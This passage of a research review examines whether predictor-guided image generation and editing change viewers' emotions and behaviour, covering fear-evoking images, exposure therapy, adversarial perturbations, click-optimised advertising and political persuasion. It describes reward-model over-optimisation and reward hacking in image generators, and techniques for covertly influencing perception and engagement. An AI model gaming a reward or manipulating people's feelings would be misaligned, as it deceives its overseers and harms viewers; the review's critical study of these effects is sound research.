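Li and colleagues tested this with pleasant feelings instead of fear. Ten people rated how each picture made them feel, from 0 (sad or unpleasant) to 1 (happy or pleasant), and the software tried to raise the rating. The average rating rose from 0.45 to 0.60 over ten steps. In the one example the paper shows, from a single participant, the predictor's estimates correlated with the ratings at 0.71.

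MindPilot is mainly meant to steer images using electrical activity recorded from the scalp (EEG), but only ratings guided this experiment. Li and colleagues report no random condition to compare the rise against, so some of it could have come from people becoming more generous in their ratings. The result still suggests that one person's ratings can steer images towards pleasure as well as fear, and that the images need not be limited to animals.

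### Exposure therapy

The main practical use Skoltech describes is exposure therapy for phobias, which Pegler and colleagues also had in mind. Someone afraid of spiders might start with cartoons, move on to photographs and videos, then look at a live spider behind glass and finally sit near one. Gurgen Soghoyan, one of the researchers, says images "of a given intensity" would be valuable for a phobia simulator.

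The experiment searched for the most frightening picture, which is rarely what a therapist needs. The software could instead score each picture by how close its rating is to a target, such as 3 out of 10 one week and 4 the next. This would be an easy change because the rest of the search could stay the same. The therapist and patient would also need to agree on how frightening the pictures should get.

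Pegler and colleagues' predictor for spider pictures could supply a reasonable first batch for this approach, and the patient's own ratings could then correct the selection. But the 2024 study didn't test whether seeing the pictures made anyone less afraid afterwards.

Researchers at TU Dresden personalised pictures more simply, by depicting what each person was worried about. *Pilot study of an anxiety induction method applying generative artificial intelligence* starts from the theory that worry is mostly verbal and abstract, and that this keeps people from vividly imagining what they fear and so lets them avoid the feelings that come with it. A picture of the feared event might make those feelings harder to avoid.

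The team generated pictures of each participant's worries and displayed them in a "Worry Gallery". Participants wore a mixed-reality headset, which made the pictures appear to be in the room around them. The 34 participants were healthy adults with an average age of about 24.

Participants reported more anxiety after the worry pictures than after neutral ones, a medium-sized difference. Their negative feelings increased and their positive ones decreased, but their heart rate and skin conductance did not rise significantly. TU Dresden's *Worry Gallery paper published* (2026) notes that anxiety was higher when people found the pictures realistic and accurate. That might be because realistic pictures are more upsetting, but being upset by a picture may also make it seem more realistic.

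The Worry Gallery involved no search, and the pictures did not change in response to anyone's reactions. The neutral pictures are also a weak comparison for judging personalisation, because a picture of somebody else's worry, such as a car crash or a hospital bed, might have made participants just as anxious as a picture of their own.

Participants may have reported more anxiety without a clear bodily change because the pictures caused anxiety too mild to affect heart rate or sweating. They may instead have given the answer they thought the researchers expected, since they saw a picture of their own worst worry and then got a questionnaire about anxiety. This is less of a problem for the evolved animals, because participants gave the same kind of rating in all three conditions.

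### Steering by brain activity

Valevicius and colleagues want to replace the ratings with brain activity. They plan to use a *decoder*, a model that estimates from a brain scan how afraid somebody is. They will evolve pictures that raise the decoder's estimate, using a different brain region each time, and then ask people whether the pictures frighten them. If searches based on one region produced frightening pictures and searches based on another did not, that would be evidence that the first region contributes to the feeling of fear.

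Researchers have already used brain signals to steer what a picture shows. In *MindPilot*, ten people memorised a target picture, and their EEG responses to other pictures guided the search for it. They rated the pictures as increasingly similar to the target as the search went on. Li and colleagues excluded four of the ten from their analysis of how well the EEG scores matched these ratings, because the recordings were poor. An earlier study, *Neuroadaptive modelling for generating images matching perceptual categories*, also used EEG to generate pictures of what participants had in mind, without asking them what it was. Participants returned one to three months later to compare the results with pictures generated from random or negative feedback.

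A viewer can recognise a target without being afraid of it. Taschereau-Dumouchel, Côté and colleagues (2024), in *Interaction between the prefrontal and visual cortices supports subjective fear*, found that visual areas can carry features related to fear even when the person feels none. A search based on those areas might therefore produce pictures of commonly feared animals that don't frighten the viewer, as happened with skin conductance.

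Scanning a viewer's brain for every picture is slow, so another option is to predict the brain's response. *Understanding Human Amygdala Function with Artificial Neural Networks* used evolutionary search to make pictures that raise the predicted response of the amygdala, a region long associated with fear. The predictions came from models that estimate brain responses from activity in Kragel's EmoNet.

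*Generative AI-based closed-loop fMRI system* (Kasahara, Oka and colleagues, 2024) describes a live loop between an image generator and a brain scanner. Taschereau-Dumouchel, who also took part in that work, now leads projects that use generative AI to change brain activity and subjective experience, according to Mila's *Portrait of Vincent Taschereau-Dumouchel*.

Using a decoder would reintroduce a predictor, but with brain activity as its input instead of pixels. The search would then favour any image that raises the decoder's estimate, even when that estimate is wrong.

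## Why a higher score may not mean a stronger reaction

Raising a predictor's score is fairly easy, but viewers' reactions usually change less than predicted, and sometimes not at all. For example, two of the three editors that Gebhardt and colleagues built lowered predicted arousal without clearly calming viewers. Some shortfall is unavoidable when software chooses pictures using an imperfect measure. A worse problem arises when the software finds pictures that the predictor scores incorrectly, which researchers can easily miss if they check the results with the same predictor.

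### Choosing the best of many pictures

Suppose software generates N pictures, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest score. Let X be a picture's score and Y the average reaction of its viewers, both measured in standard deviations from their averages. If X and Y are jointly normal with correlation r, then

Y = rX + √(1 − r²) · ε

where ε is random noise unrelated to the score. The software chooses on X alone, so the noise averages out to zero for the chosen picture. Its expected reaction is therefore

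E[Y] = r · E[largest of N standard normal draws]

| Pictures to choose from | Expected score of the winner | Expected reaction if r = 0.6 | Expected reaction if r = 0.26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.50 | 0.65 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.94 | 0.84 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 2.31 | 1.00 |

*Standard deviations above the average picture*

A mediocre predictor is still useful. With r = 0.6 and only ten pictures, the top-scoring picture moves viewers more than the average picture would in about 85% of cases. But each tenfold increase in the number of pictures helps less than the last. Going from 10 pictures to 100 raises the expected reaction by 0.58 standard deviations, while going from 1,000 to 10,000 raises it by only 0.37. With 100 pictures, improving the predictor from r = 0.6 to 0.78 would help as much as generating another 900 pictures.

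The highest-scoring of 1,000 pictures is 3.24 standard deviations above average in score but only 1.94 in reaction, because its high score is probably partly due to chance. This needn't mislead anyone, since a well-calibrated predictor allows for it by giving scores that vary less than people's reactions do.

The calculation depends on using the right r. Researchers usually measure r on a varied collection of pictures, while an editor chooses between versions of one picture. Jing and colleagues found that a memorability predictor trained on varied scenes reached a correlation of only 0.26 when all the pictures showed the same kind of object. With r at 0.26, choosing the best of 1,000 pictures gains less than choosing the best of ten with r at 0.6. The standard deviation is also likely to be smaller, because versions of one picture differ less from each other than pictures in a varied collection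 do.

### Searching for the predictor's mistakes

According to this formula, a longer search always helps at least a little, but experiments on language models show that it can do harm. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) studied predictors of which of two answers a person would prefer. Collecting enough human judgments would have cost too much, so the study used a "gold" model in place of people. This model labelled the training data for the other predictors and provided the true score of every answer.

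The team then optimised answers for the trained predictors, either by picking the best of n or by reinforcement learning. The gold score rose at first and then fell, even though the software was still pursuing a higher predicted score. For picking the best of n, the curve was

R(d) = d(α − βd)

Here R is the gain in the gold score, and d is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the chosen answers have moved from what the language model would normally write. The numbers α and β depend on the predictor. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls back to zero at twice that distance. Picking the best of ten answers gives a d of about 1.2 and picking the best of 1,000 gives about 2.4, so d grows slowly with the number of answers. Reinforcement learning can reach much larger values of d.

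*Over-optimisation* occurs when the score keeps rising while the reaction it stands for levels off or falls. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses a stricter definition, which requires the true reward to fall. It also cites a similar rise and fall in methods that train directly on people's preferences, with no separate predictor.

Adversarial examples help explain why a score can rise without a stronger reaction. An *adversarial example* is a picture with a small change calculated to make a network give the wrong output. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of a picture's pixel values. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 of these values. Randomly raising or lowering each value by two brightness levels hardly affects the sum, because the changes mostly cancel out. But software that knows the weights can shift every value by two levels in whichever direction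 raises the sum. If the weights are all the same size, this moves the score about 388 times (the square root of 150,528) as far as typical random noise does.

Real predictors are more complicated than a weighted sum, but they behave much like one when changes to the image are small. An editor could therefore raise the fear score of the street at dusk by adding a faint speckle that viewers ignore. A search that works through a generator is less able to do this, because the generator can only produce certain kinds of picture. It can still find images that the predictor scores wrongly. For example, Pegler and colleagues generated images that scored 157 on a scale that ends at 100.

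### Over-optimisation in image generators

Researchers often call this problem *reward hacking* when it happens during reinforcement learning. Hong, Kao and colleagues (*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, 2026) trained the image generator Janus-Pro on several rewards. When the reward came from HPS, a predictor of which pictures people prefer, colours became unrealistically strong. When it came from an object detector, scenes became simpler, with the object in the middle. Under every reward, the generator produced bent tennis rackets, extra limbs and, in one case, a human body merged with a bear's head.

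The team then tested whether predictors give lower scores to pictures with such faults. They assembled 202 pairs of pictures, each pair showing the same prompt with and without a fault. HPS gave the faultless picture the higher score in 108 pairs, little better than the 101 expected by chance. A predictor of beauty did so in only 84, and ImageReward, the best of the eight existing scoring methods, in only 133.

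One of the paper's results makes the damage look less severe. On WISE, a benchmark for image generators, training on HPS raised the realism score from 0.36 to 0.45, and every other reward raised it too. The pictures may have improved overall despite the extra limbs, or the benchmark may also fail to detect them. Adding a fault detector that the team built from about 200 example pictures raised the score to 0.58.

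Whether such faults matter depends on the target emotion. A man with a bear's head might help an editor who wants to frighten viewers, but it would not help one who wants to calm them.

Over-optimised pictures can also look normal. Chen and Pan (2026), in *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*, studied a generator that scores its own pictures for how well they match the prompt. During training, these scores rose while the average score from three outside predictors fell. The pictures remained sharp and varied but matched their prompts less closely. In one, a cat that had faced the window now faced the viewer, and in another, a white truck became a van.

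Chen and Pan also measured how well the generator's scores agreed with those of the outside predictors. Even when they kept the scoring part of the network fixed, the rank correlation fell from 0.76 to 0.18 as the generator moved away from its original behaviour. In the earlier formula, this drop would reduce the gain from picking the best of 100 pictures from about 1.9 to 0.45 standard deviations. So the r that researchers measure before a search may be much too high for the pictures the search produces.

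Updating the scoring part on pictures it had labelled itself helped only briefly. Having the outside predictors score one picture in 16 worked much better. However, two of the three outside predictors were HPS and ImageReward, which Hong and colleagues found often miss obvious faults. Chen and Pan's case is stronger because the pictures also did worse on a separate test of whether they matched the prompt.

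Stopping training early is a partial remedy that avoids the worst pictures, but *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) points out that it leaves the cause in place. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) reduces the problem by making the predictor less sensitive to small changes before calculating its gradient. *PAST* (2026) offers another remedy but still describes reward hacking in diffusion models as unresolved.

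### Testing with the same predictor

Suppose an edit raises a picture's fear score by 1 point, of which 0.3 is a real increase in fear and 0.7 is the predictor's error. If the same predictor evaluates the edit, it will report the full point. A second predictor that makes none of the same errors will report 0.3 on average. A close relative of the first predictor, which shares half of its error, will report

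0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.65

Testing is circular when the predictor that scores the images is closely related to the one used to optimise them. Two predictors can be related because they learned from the same pictures, have the same design or started from the same network. In the MUSE experiments, the lead over an older system shrank from 37 percentage points to less than four when the team switched to a classifier trained on other pictures.

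Zhan and colleagues provide a less obvious example. They trained their emotion editor partly with TRIBE v2, a model that predicts how a person's brain would respond to a picture. Training rewarded edits that changed the predicted response in emotion-related brain regions. After training, the editor's internal activity matched TRIBE's predictions for those regions more closely, with the score rising from 0.258 to 0.478. The team did not scan anyone's brain, and some improvement was to be expected because training had pushed the editor towards TRIBE's predictions.

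A predictor doesn't automatically favour the system it came from, though. Zhan and colleagues measured accuracy with a predictor from an older editor, EmoEditor. The predictor matched only 45.75% of EmoEditor's own pictures to the requested emotion.

Some teams test with a different measure from the one they used in training. *From Handcrafted to Generative* (2026) describes a generator of icons for Amazon's Alexa+ assistant, trained to keep the lines of each drawing apart. The generator might have learned quirks of the tool that measured this in training, and testing with the same tool would not have revealed them, so the team used a different judge on 1,000 new concepts.

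Human evaluation helps only if the raters are independent and are asked what they felt. *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization* (2026) keeps its training reward separate from its automatic tests, but its human evaluation covers only 30 prompts, with one of the paper's authors as the only rater. For *IECLA* (2026), a method for planning emotional edits, 40 independent reviewers rated pictures without knowing which method had produced them. They judged how well each picture expressed the target emotion and how natural it looked, so the study doesn't show what the reviewers felt.

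### Can changes too small to notice affect people?

An adversarial change can completely alter a network's output while the picture looks the same to a person, though it might still influence people slightly. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) tested this with changes that a group of networks had helped to design.

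In the first experiment, 38 people saw pictures very briefly and chose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog". The changes made to the pictures shifted each pixel value by up to 32 of 256 levels. People chose the wrong label four to nine percentage points more often when the change was designed to favour it than when the team added the same change upside down.

The later experiments used smaller changes and gave people as long as they liked. In one of them, 389 people saw two versions of the same picture, such as an omelette, with one changed towards "cat" and the other towards some other object. In some rounds they had to say which version looked more like a cat, and in others which looked more like the other object. Asking both questions helps because someone who simply picked the clearer or less distorted version would give the same answer to both and score 50% overall.

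When people chose between versions of an image, their choice matched the networks' prediction about 56% of the time. With the smallest change, of two levels, it matched 52% of the time. The output of a neural network that had not helped to design the changes matched the prediction in 85.3% of cases.

Veerabadran and colleagues argue that even a weak effect could matter across a large population. A shift from 50% to 52% would mean 20,000 extra choices per million. But the participants were choosing between nearly identical pictures and had no other basis for their choice. When people had to classify a single altered picture, they made few errors even with changes of 16 levels. A tiny change would presumably have even less influence on someone choosing between two politicians or two brands of coffee.

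Changes of 16 levels may also be noticeable. A survey of 330 people in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) used a change of 8 levels as its example of a highly altered picture, and a change of one level to warn participants that some alterations are hard to spot. The two-level result is therefore the best evidence that an unnoticed change can affect people, but its effect was also the weakest.

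Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers were more sceptical in an earlier paper, *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020). They found that people's agreement with networks fell nearly to chance when the choice of pictures and possible answers was controlled. People often seemed to guess from simple features such as colour. Veerabadran and colleagues ruled out some of these explanations by asking both questions about the same pair, but the change to the image may still have added a faint cat-like texture that people used as a clue when they had no other.

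### Larger changes and robust networks

The choice of network makes a big difference. A *robust* network has been trained on adversarial examples with the correct labels, so small changes to an image are less likely to fool it. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) used robust and ordinary networks to alter photographs of animals. The 119 participants saw each picture for 0.2 seconds and said which of nine kinds of animal it was.

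After a robust network changed the images, about 90% of people's answers no longer named the original animal. When the changes targeted a particular animal, people chose that animal about 60% of the time, compared with 11% expected by chance. Changes of the same size from an ordinary network did not make people more likely to choose the target animal. People needed about twice as much change as a similar robust network did to make the same number of mistakes.

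These effects are far larger than those in the Veerabadran experiments, but the changes to the images were also far larger. The team limited the total distance between the original and altered pictures to 30, on a scale where two unrelated photographs are typically 130 apart. Spread evenly, a distance of 30 changes each pixel value by about 20 out of 255 levels, which is ten times the smallest change in the Veerabadran study and enough to draw faint features of another animal. The experiment shows that a fairly small, well-chosen change can alter what people see, but not that people would fail to notice the change.

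Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) show in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* that robust networks still make many mistakes that people don't. They searched BigGAN's latent space for 1,008 pictures to which two robust networks confidently assigned different labels, such as "lion" and "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two labels. Each network's label matched people's choices about half the time (48.6% to 51.3%), while the majority choice of other participants matched them at least 85% of the time.

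The first figure is weaker evidence against the networks than it seems. The two networks always gave opposite answers, so every human choice matched exactly one of them and the average had to be about 50%. A fairer test used 17 other robust networks that were not used to make the pictures. They matched people's choices 67.3% of the time, while people matched one another 81.3% of the time. A robust network is therefore a better guide for a search than an ordinary one, but the search can still find pictures for which its predictions are wrong.

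### From perception to feeling

In these experiments, people reported what they saw. Veerabadran and colleagues say it is still unknown whether similar changes could affect emotional judgments, such as how trustworthy a politician looks. Two newer studies are more relevant to emotion, but they didn't measure feelings either.

Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering Human Perceptual Variability*, generated faces whose expressions a network could not clearly classify, for example as anger or fear. They analysed answers from 66 people, who saw each face for 0.2 seconds and chose one of six emotions. For nearly 80% of the faces, more than 60% of the answers named one of the two intended emotions, compared with the third expected from guessing. The network therefore predicted fairly well which emotions people would see. However,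 the faces were entirely new rather than slightly altered.

The other study, *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues, 2025), recorded from groups of neurons in monkeys' inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the brain's main pathway for recognising objects. The researchers fitted a robust network to the recordings overnight and used it to alter new pictures. The next day, they showed the monkeys the original and altered versions.

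The changes were nearly invisible, but they strongly affected the neurons. At one recording site, ordinary pictures produced between 54 and 294 electrical spikes per second, while the altered pictures produced 514 on average. Each picture needed its own change, because the model predicted that no single pattern would work for all of them. The model also predicted larger effects than the team measured, so here too the score rose more than the response did.

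The researchers speculate that such changes could eventually influence regions like the amygdala, perhaps through augmented-reality glasses. They didn't test this, and their results suggest a reason to doubt it, because if neurons can respond so differently to two pictures that look the same, strong neural activity doesn't necessarily change what an animal sees, let alone feels.

### Strong activation and weak feelings

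*Assessment of human emotional reactions to visual stimuli*, a University of Notre Dame study, asked people what they felt when they looked at pictures made to strongly activate a chosen layer or sub-layer of Inception, a network that recognises objects. Each picture began as grey noise, and software repeatedly adjusted its pixels to increase that activity until the picture stopped changing. The results were dreamlike patterns with no clear subject.

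The team made five pictures for each of 144 layers, 720 in all, and 150 people rated the pictures' valence and arousal on sliders from 0 to 100. Each person saw 48 pictures, so about 50 people rated each layer's pictures and about ten rated each picture.

Pictures for some layers produced ratings clearly above or below the neutral 50, while pictures for other layers produced ratings close to it. Pictures for layers deep in the network did not have consistently stronger or weaker effects than those for layers near its input. Hue and visual clutter helped explain differences in arousal. Together, the six simple visual properties accounted for 37% of those differences, but they did not significantly predict valence.

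For some layers, one group of viewers found the pictures pleasant and calming, while another found them unpleasant and arousing. An average rating would hide this split.

Every picture in the study strongly activated its part of the network, but only some moved people. This is unsurprising, because Inception had learned to recognise objects and had no training on emotions. Still, it shows that a picture can activate a network very strongly without having much effect on a viewer.

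The evidence that particular layers produce particular feelings is weaker. Two ratings for each of 144 layers give 288 possible comparisons with neutral, and about 14 of them would look significant by chance at the 5% level. The most striking layers are also the most likely to have benefited from luck, like the winning picture in the selection calculation. A new group of viewers should rate new pictures from those layers before anyone uses them to improve moods, as the researchers hope to do.

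### How to test a claim of emotional impact

A convincing test needs viewers whose ratings weren't used to train the predictor or choose the edits. It also needs the unedited pictures mixed in with the edited ones as a control.

Some comparison pictures should have edits of the same size that don't aim to raise the score. Otherwise people may react just because a picture looks altered. Veerabadran and colleagues did this by flipping their changes, which kept their size but removed most of their effect on the networks. An emotion editor could make an equally large change in a random direction, or aim for a lower score.

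Finally, researchers should measure a reaction that the predictor wasn't trained to predict. If it learned from fear ratings, they could also record how soon viewers look away, or ask viewers to describe the picture the next day. These measures may give different results, as ratings and skin conductance did when Valevicius and colleagues evolved frightening pictures, so researchers should decide in advance which one to rely on.

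The test also needs enough people. If each person sees both versions, detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations takes about 200 participants (with the usual 5% threshold and an 80% chance of success). The editing study by Gebhardt and colleagues had 56, enough to reliably detect only differences nearly twice that size or larger, so it may have missed a small calming effect from their two simpler editors.

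The GANalyze memory experiment already had most of these features. An equivalent experiment on the same team's valence edits would need little more than a few hundred viewers and a measure besides their ratings.

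## From feeling to behaviour: engagement, advertising and persuasion

People who make a picture more moving usually want viewers to do something, such as keep scrolling, buy a pair of shoes or support a new law. A feeling might hold viewers' attention, attention might lead them to act, and acting might change what they believe. Viewers can also skip steps, as when someone clicks on a picture of a shoe just because they can see the shoe clearly.

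If an image influenced people only through what they feel, the effect would shrink at each step. Suppose an edit raises fear by 0.3 standard deviations, each standard deviation of fear adds 0.3 standard deviations of viewing time, and each standard deviation of viewing time adds 0.1 standard deviations of support for a law. The edit then raises support by 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.009 standard deviations, which hardly any experiment could detect. Showing convincingly that a picture frightens people therefore provides little evidence that it changes their views.

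### Did calmer pictures shorten browsing?

In *Regressor-Guided Generative Image Editing Balances User Emotions to Reduce Time Spent Online*, another version of their paper on calming social media feeds, Gebhardt, Willardt and colleagues (2025) tested whether people leave a feed sooner when its pictures are less emotional. They took 812 pictures from influencers' Instagram posts about fitness and travel, and ran each through their diffusion editor eight times. An annotator picked the best version of each and discarded 47 pictures that had faults in every version. Many of the others had barely changed, so the team used only the 268 that had visibly changed, about a third of the original sample, in the test feed.

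The team randomly assigned people to a feed with the original pictures, greyscale copies or the edited versions. After 30 seconds, a button appeared that let them switch to a second feed of unaltered pictures. The whole session lasted five minutes. The experiment therefore measured how soon people switched feeds, not how long they would spend online. Of the 188 people in the final sample, 39 answered incorrectly when asked whether they could switch, though they stayed about as long as everyone else.

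People who saw the edited pictures switched sooner than those who saw the originals, by 0.41 of a standard deviation (p = 0.024). Greyscale had almost the same effect, at 0.39. (The paper prints p = 0.003 for greyscale, but with about 60 people in each group, an effect of that size would give a p of about 0.03.)

These results depend on leaving out nine people who stayed in the first feed for the full five minutes. Gebhardt and colleagues excluded them because staying "contradicted the study instructions" and suggested that they were distracted. But the procedure allowed people to stay, and one would expect someone who found the feed engaging to stay to the end. Six of the nine had seen the edited pictures, two the greyscale versions and one the originals. With all nine included, the three groups did not differ in how long they stayed.

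The paper doesn't give average times, but invented ones can show why nine people matter so much. Suppose 57 people left the edited feed after an average of 100 seconds and 61 left the original feed after an average of 120. Adding six people at 300 seconds to the edited group raises its average to 119, and adding one to the original group raises its average to 123, so the gap shrinks from 20 seconds to four.

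Another version of the paper more cautiously treats the comparison among people who left as exploratory. This reading is better because the team decided on the exclusion after looking at the data, and the exclusion removed the longest stays mainly from the group that was supposed to leave early.

### Did emotion explain the difference?

Even if people left the edited feed sooner, the experiment doesn't show that they left because they were calmer, since the three groups reported similar arousal. Gebhardt and colleagues note that people differ a lot in how they rate their feelings, and each person saw only one kind of feed, so the experiment could have missed a small difference.

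The evidence from valence is also weak. Direct comparisons with the original feed found no significant differences in average ratings. The averages were slightly above neutral for the original pictures (p = 0.031) and not significantly different from neutral for the other two groups, but nearly equal averages can fall on opposite sides of the significance threshold.

A simpler explanation is that the edited pictures were less interesting. The editor sometimes shrank a picture's subject or removed it. Greyscale pictures are duller too, and they worked about as well. Boredom and calm would both make people press the button, and the ratings don't distinguish between the two. Gebhardt and colleagues accept that their results don't settle whether emotion was the cause.

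### Would more emotional pictures hold people longer?

Gebhardt and colleagues made pictures both calmer and more stirring, but tested only the calmer ones on people and checked the others with the predictor alone. Their study therefore leaves untested whether more stirring pictures make people stay longer, as one might expect if calmer ones make them leave sooner.

Raising engagement is probably harder than lowering it. Almost any change can spoil a good photograph, and removing its subject certainly will. Influencers already choose their best pictures and use filters to make them more appealing, so an editor has less room to improve them. More arousal may also drive some people away, because a disgusting picture can be very arousing and many people would quickly scroll past it.

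Research on existing posts gives some reason to expect an effect. Gebhardt and colleagues cite studies in which highly arousing content spread further, whether it was pleasant or unpleasant, and one in which sadness reduced the spread of moral content. A review of such work concluded that high arousal and positive valence tend to increase engagement. This suggests that people are more likely to share a picture that makes them angry or amazed than one that makes them sad.

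However, stirring posts differ from dull ones in many other ways. A rescue video may spread because it is news, and editing a holiday photograph to raise its arousal score doesn't make it news. A better test would use the same two-feed design with pictures edited to be more arousing, and a rule set in advance for how to treat people who never leave.

### Predicting likes and comments

Social networks and online shops record what people do after seeing a picture, so a neural network can learn to predict that behaviour instead of feelings.

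Watanabe, Togo and colleagues (2024), in *Text-Guided Image Editing Based on Post Score for Gaining Attention*, built an editor of this kind for people who post on Instagram. A user might ask it to turn a photograph's background into a sunset. GPT-3 rewrites the request in four ways, an image editor carries out each version, and a predictor scores the four results. The software keeps the highest-scoring picture.

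The predictor uses the picture, the text of the post, an estimate of how beautiful the picture is, and its category, such as food or travel. It estimates how likely the post is to fall into each of K classes of engagement rate, which the team calculated from likes and comments. The score is

Σₖ (k − 1) · ŷₖ

where ŷₖ is the probability of the k-th class. With three classes and probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, the score is 0 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.3 = 1.1.

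Choosing the best of four gives only a modest advantage. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the winner will be about one standard deviation above average. Four versions of the same sunset probably don't differ much, so one standard deviation may be small. The text of the post also stays the same, so editing the image can't change whatever part of the engagement comes from the text.

In experiments by Watanabe and colleagues, people judged edited pictures from real Instagram posts. Pictures edited with the new method made a more positive impression than those from earlier editors. A good impression may lead to more likes, but it differs from the engagement rate that the predictor estimates.

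### Training a generator to win clicks

*CTR-Driven Advertising Image Generation with Multimodal Large Language Models* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes a generator trained to make advertising pictures that get more clicks. CTR stands for *click-through rate*, the share of showings that lead to a click. Many of the team work at the Chinese online retailer JD.com.

Office chairs and water bottles have different click-through rates whatever the background, so the predictor compares two pictures of the same product and estimates which will have the higher rate. The team trained it on 1.15 million pairs of real advertisements. It also receives product information such as the title and category, because a background that suits running shoes may not suit lipstick.

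The predictor picked the better picture in 58.6% of new pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. General-purpose models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did no better than chance, though newer general-purpose models may do better.

Part of the problem is that click rates are noisy. If 2% of showings lead to a click, a picture shown 1,000 times gets about 20 clicks, give or take four or five by luck. The test accepted pairs in which both pictures had at least 1,000 showings and their rates differed by at least 5%, which could mean 21 clicks against 20. In some pairs, the "better" picture was probably just luckier, so even a perfect predictor would sometimes appear to be wrong.

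To train the generator, a multimodal model first writes two descriptions of a background. For a running shoe, these might be a track at sunrise and a plain white table. Stable Diffusion paints each background around the photograph of the product, leaving the product itself unchanged, and the predictor picks the picture that it expects to get more clicks. Training then reduces

−log σ( β log [P(y⁺) / P₀(y⁺)] − β log [P(y⁻) / P₀(y⁻)] )

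Here y⁺ is the winning description and y⁻ is the losing one. P is the probability the model now gives a description, and P₀ is the probability it gave before this training. σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model may move from its starting point.

At the start, both ratios are 1, so the expression is −log σ(0), or about 0.69. Suppose β is 1, and training makes the track 1.5 times as likely as before and the table half as likely. The difference between the two logarithms is about 1.10, σ(1.10) is 0.75, and the expression falls to about 0.29. Over 32,000 product samples, the model learns to write the kinds of description that the predictor scores highly.

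Click training also made the backgrounds less suited to the products. Advertising professionals judged the backgrounds for 1,000 randomly chosen products and found 84% suitable before click training, but only 60% after five rounds. For example, a sporty background might raise the score for trainers and then appear behind cosmetics. This resembles the over-optimisation seen in other image generators.

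Chen and colleagues reduced the damage by adding a second part to the training, which makes a winning description more likely when the model is given the right product than when it is given a wrong one, such as text describing something else. With this addition, 80% of the backgrounds still suited the product after five rounds.

### From predicted clicks to real ones

The team then tested the pictures on shoppers for one week, with more than 10 million showings. Pictures from the generator trained on clicks had a click-through rate 7.4% higher than pictures from the same generator before that training. If the original rate was 2%, the new one would be about 2.15%, or about 15 extra clicks for every 10,000 showings.

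Training the generator with older, less accurate predictors gave gains of only 3.7% and 3.9%. This is good evidence that a better predictor leads to more real clicks, even though the best one was right less than 60% of the time. A small advantage in each comparison can add up when a generator learns from thousands of products.

Advertising professionals made sure the backgrounds suited the products before any picture went live, so the test doesn't show what the generator would achieve alone. The results varied by category, from 3.2% for digital products to 9.5% for beauty products. For digital products, the version without the second part of the training did better, at 5.8%.

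In a separate test with more than 60 million showings, adding the generated pictures raised the click-through rate by 2%. This is probably closer to what a shop would gain in practice, because its existing pictures work reasonably well.

*Creative4U* (2025) describes a system that chooses among existing advertising pictures on Taobao, another large Chinese shopping site. In month-long live tests, it did better than a *bandit* method, which uses clicks to learn which pictures to show more often. The team ran the tests both with and without Taobao's online ranker, which makes the final choice of what each shopper sees.

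| | Click-through rate | Revenue per thousand showings | Conversion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the online ranker | +2.4% | +2.08% | +0.96% |
| With the online ranker | +1.32% | +1.34% | +0.35% |

*Gains over the bandit method, from Creative4U. The conversion rate measures how often shoppers go on to buy.*

Revenue rose along with clicks, so at least some of the people the pictures attracted were interested in buying. But the gains were roughly half as large when the ranker was also in use, so a platform that already sorts pictures well has less to gain from another predictor.

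A high predicted score can also be badly wrong. *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing* (2026) used a predictor trained on past campaigns to help write advertising messages. In one experiment, the message with the highest predicted score finished 43rd out of 50. The paper recommends using the predictor to improve a set of candidates, then choosing among them with a live test. The experiment tested messages rather than images, but the same caution applies to any search that keeps only the top-scoring candidate.

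The advertising tests are the best evidence that optimising pictures with a predictor changes what people do, but they are not evidence about emotion, because the shoppers were never asked how they felt. A warm kitchen behind a kettle, for example, may please people or may only make the kettle easier to see.

### Political views, donations and sharing

Getting someone to click is much easier than changing their mind about a political issue. In the experiments on optimised pictures, Gebhardt and colleagues measured when people left a feed, and the advertising teams measured clicks and sales. None of them tested whether a more emotional version of a picture changed anyone's political views, or made people donate or share more.

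The evidence for text is better. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports large experiments in which people talked with an AI about political topics. The conversations had sizeable effects on political behaviour. The experiments also measured attitudes, for example towards a petition and the organisation behind it. According to the paper, earlier research on AI persuasion looked almost entirely at attitudes, and in other fields effects on attitudes and behaviour don't always match.

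These results may not apply to pictures, because a chatbot can give reasons, answer objections and change its approach when one argument fails. A picture is the same for everyone who sees it, unless someone makes a different version for each viewer.

A picture can persuade by causing an emotion or by changing what viewers believe, and the two are easy to confuse. Suppose a campaign for more police funding shows voters a picture of a street at dusk, edited to include a broken streetlamp and a figure in a doorway. Some voters may support the campaign because the picture frightens them. Others may support it only because they believe the street has a broken lamp and a stranger in it. The second group has responded to false information, and a caption making the same claim might have persuaded them equally well.

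An experiment could separate the two by adding a less frightening version with the same lamp and figure. If both versions changed people's views equally, the fear would have added nothing. The experiment should also record an action, such as a donation, and contact people again some weeks later to see whether the effect lasted.

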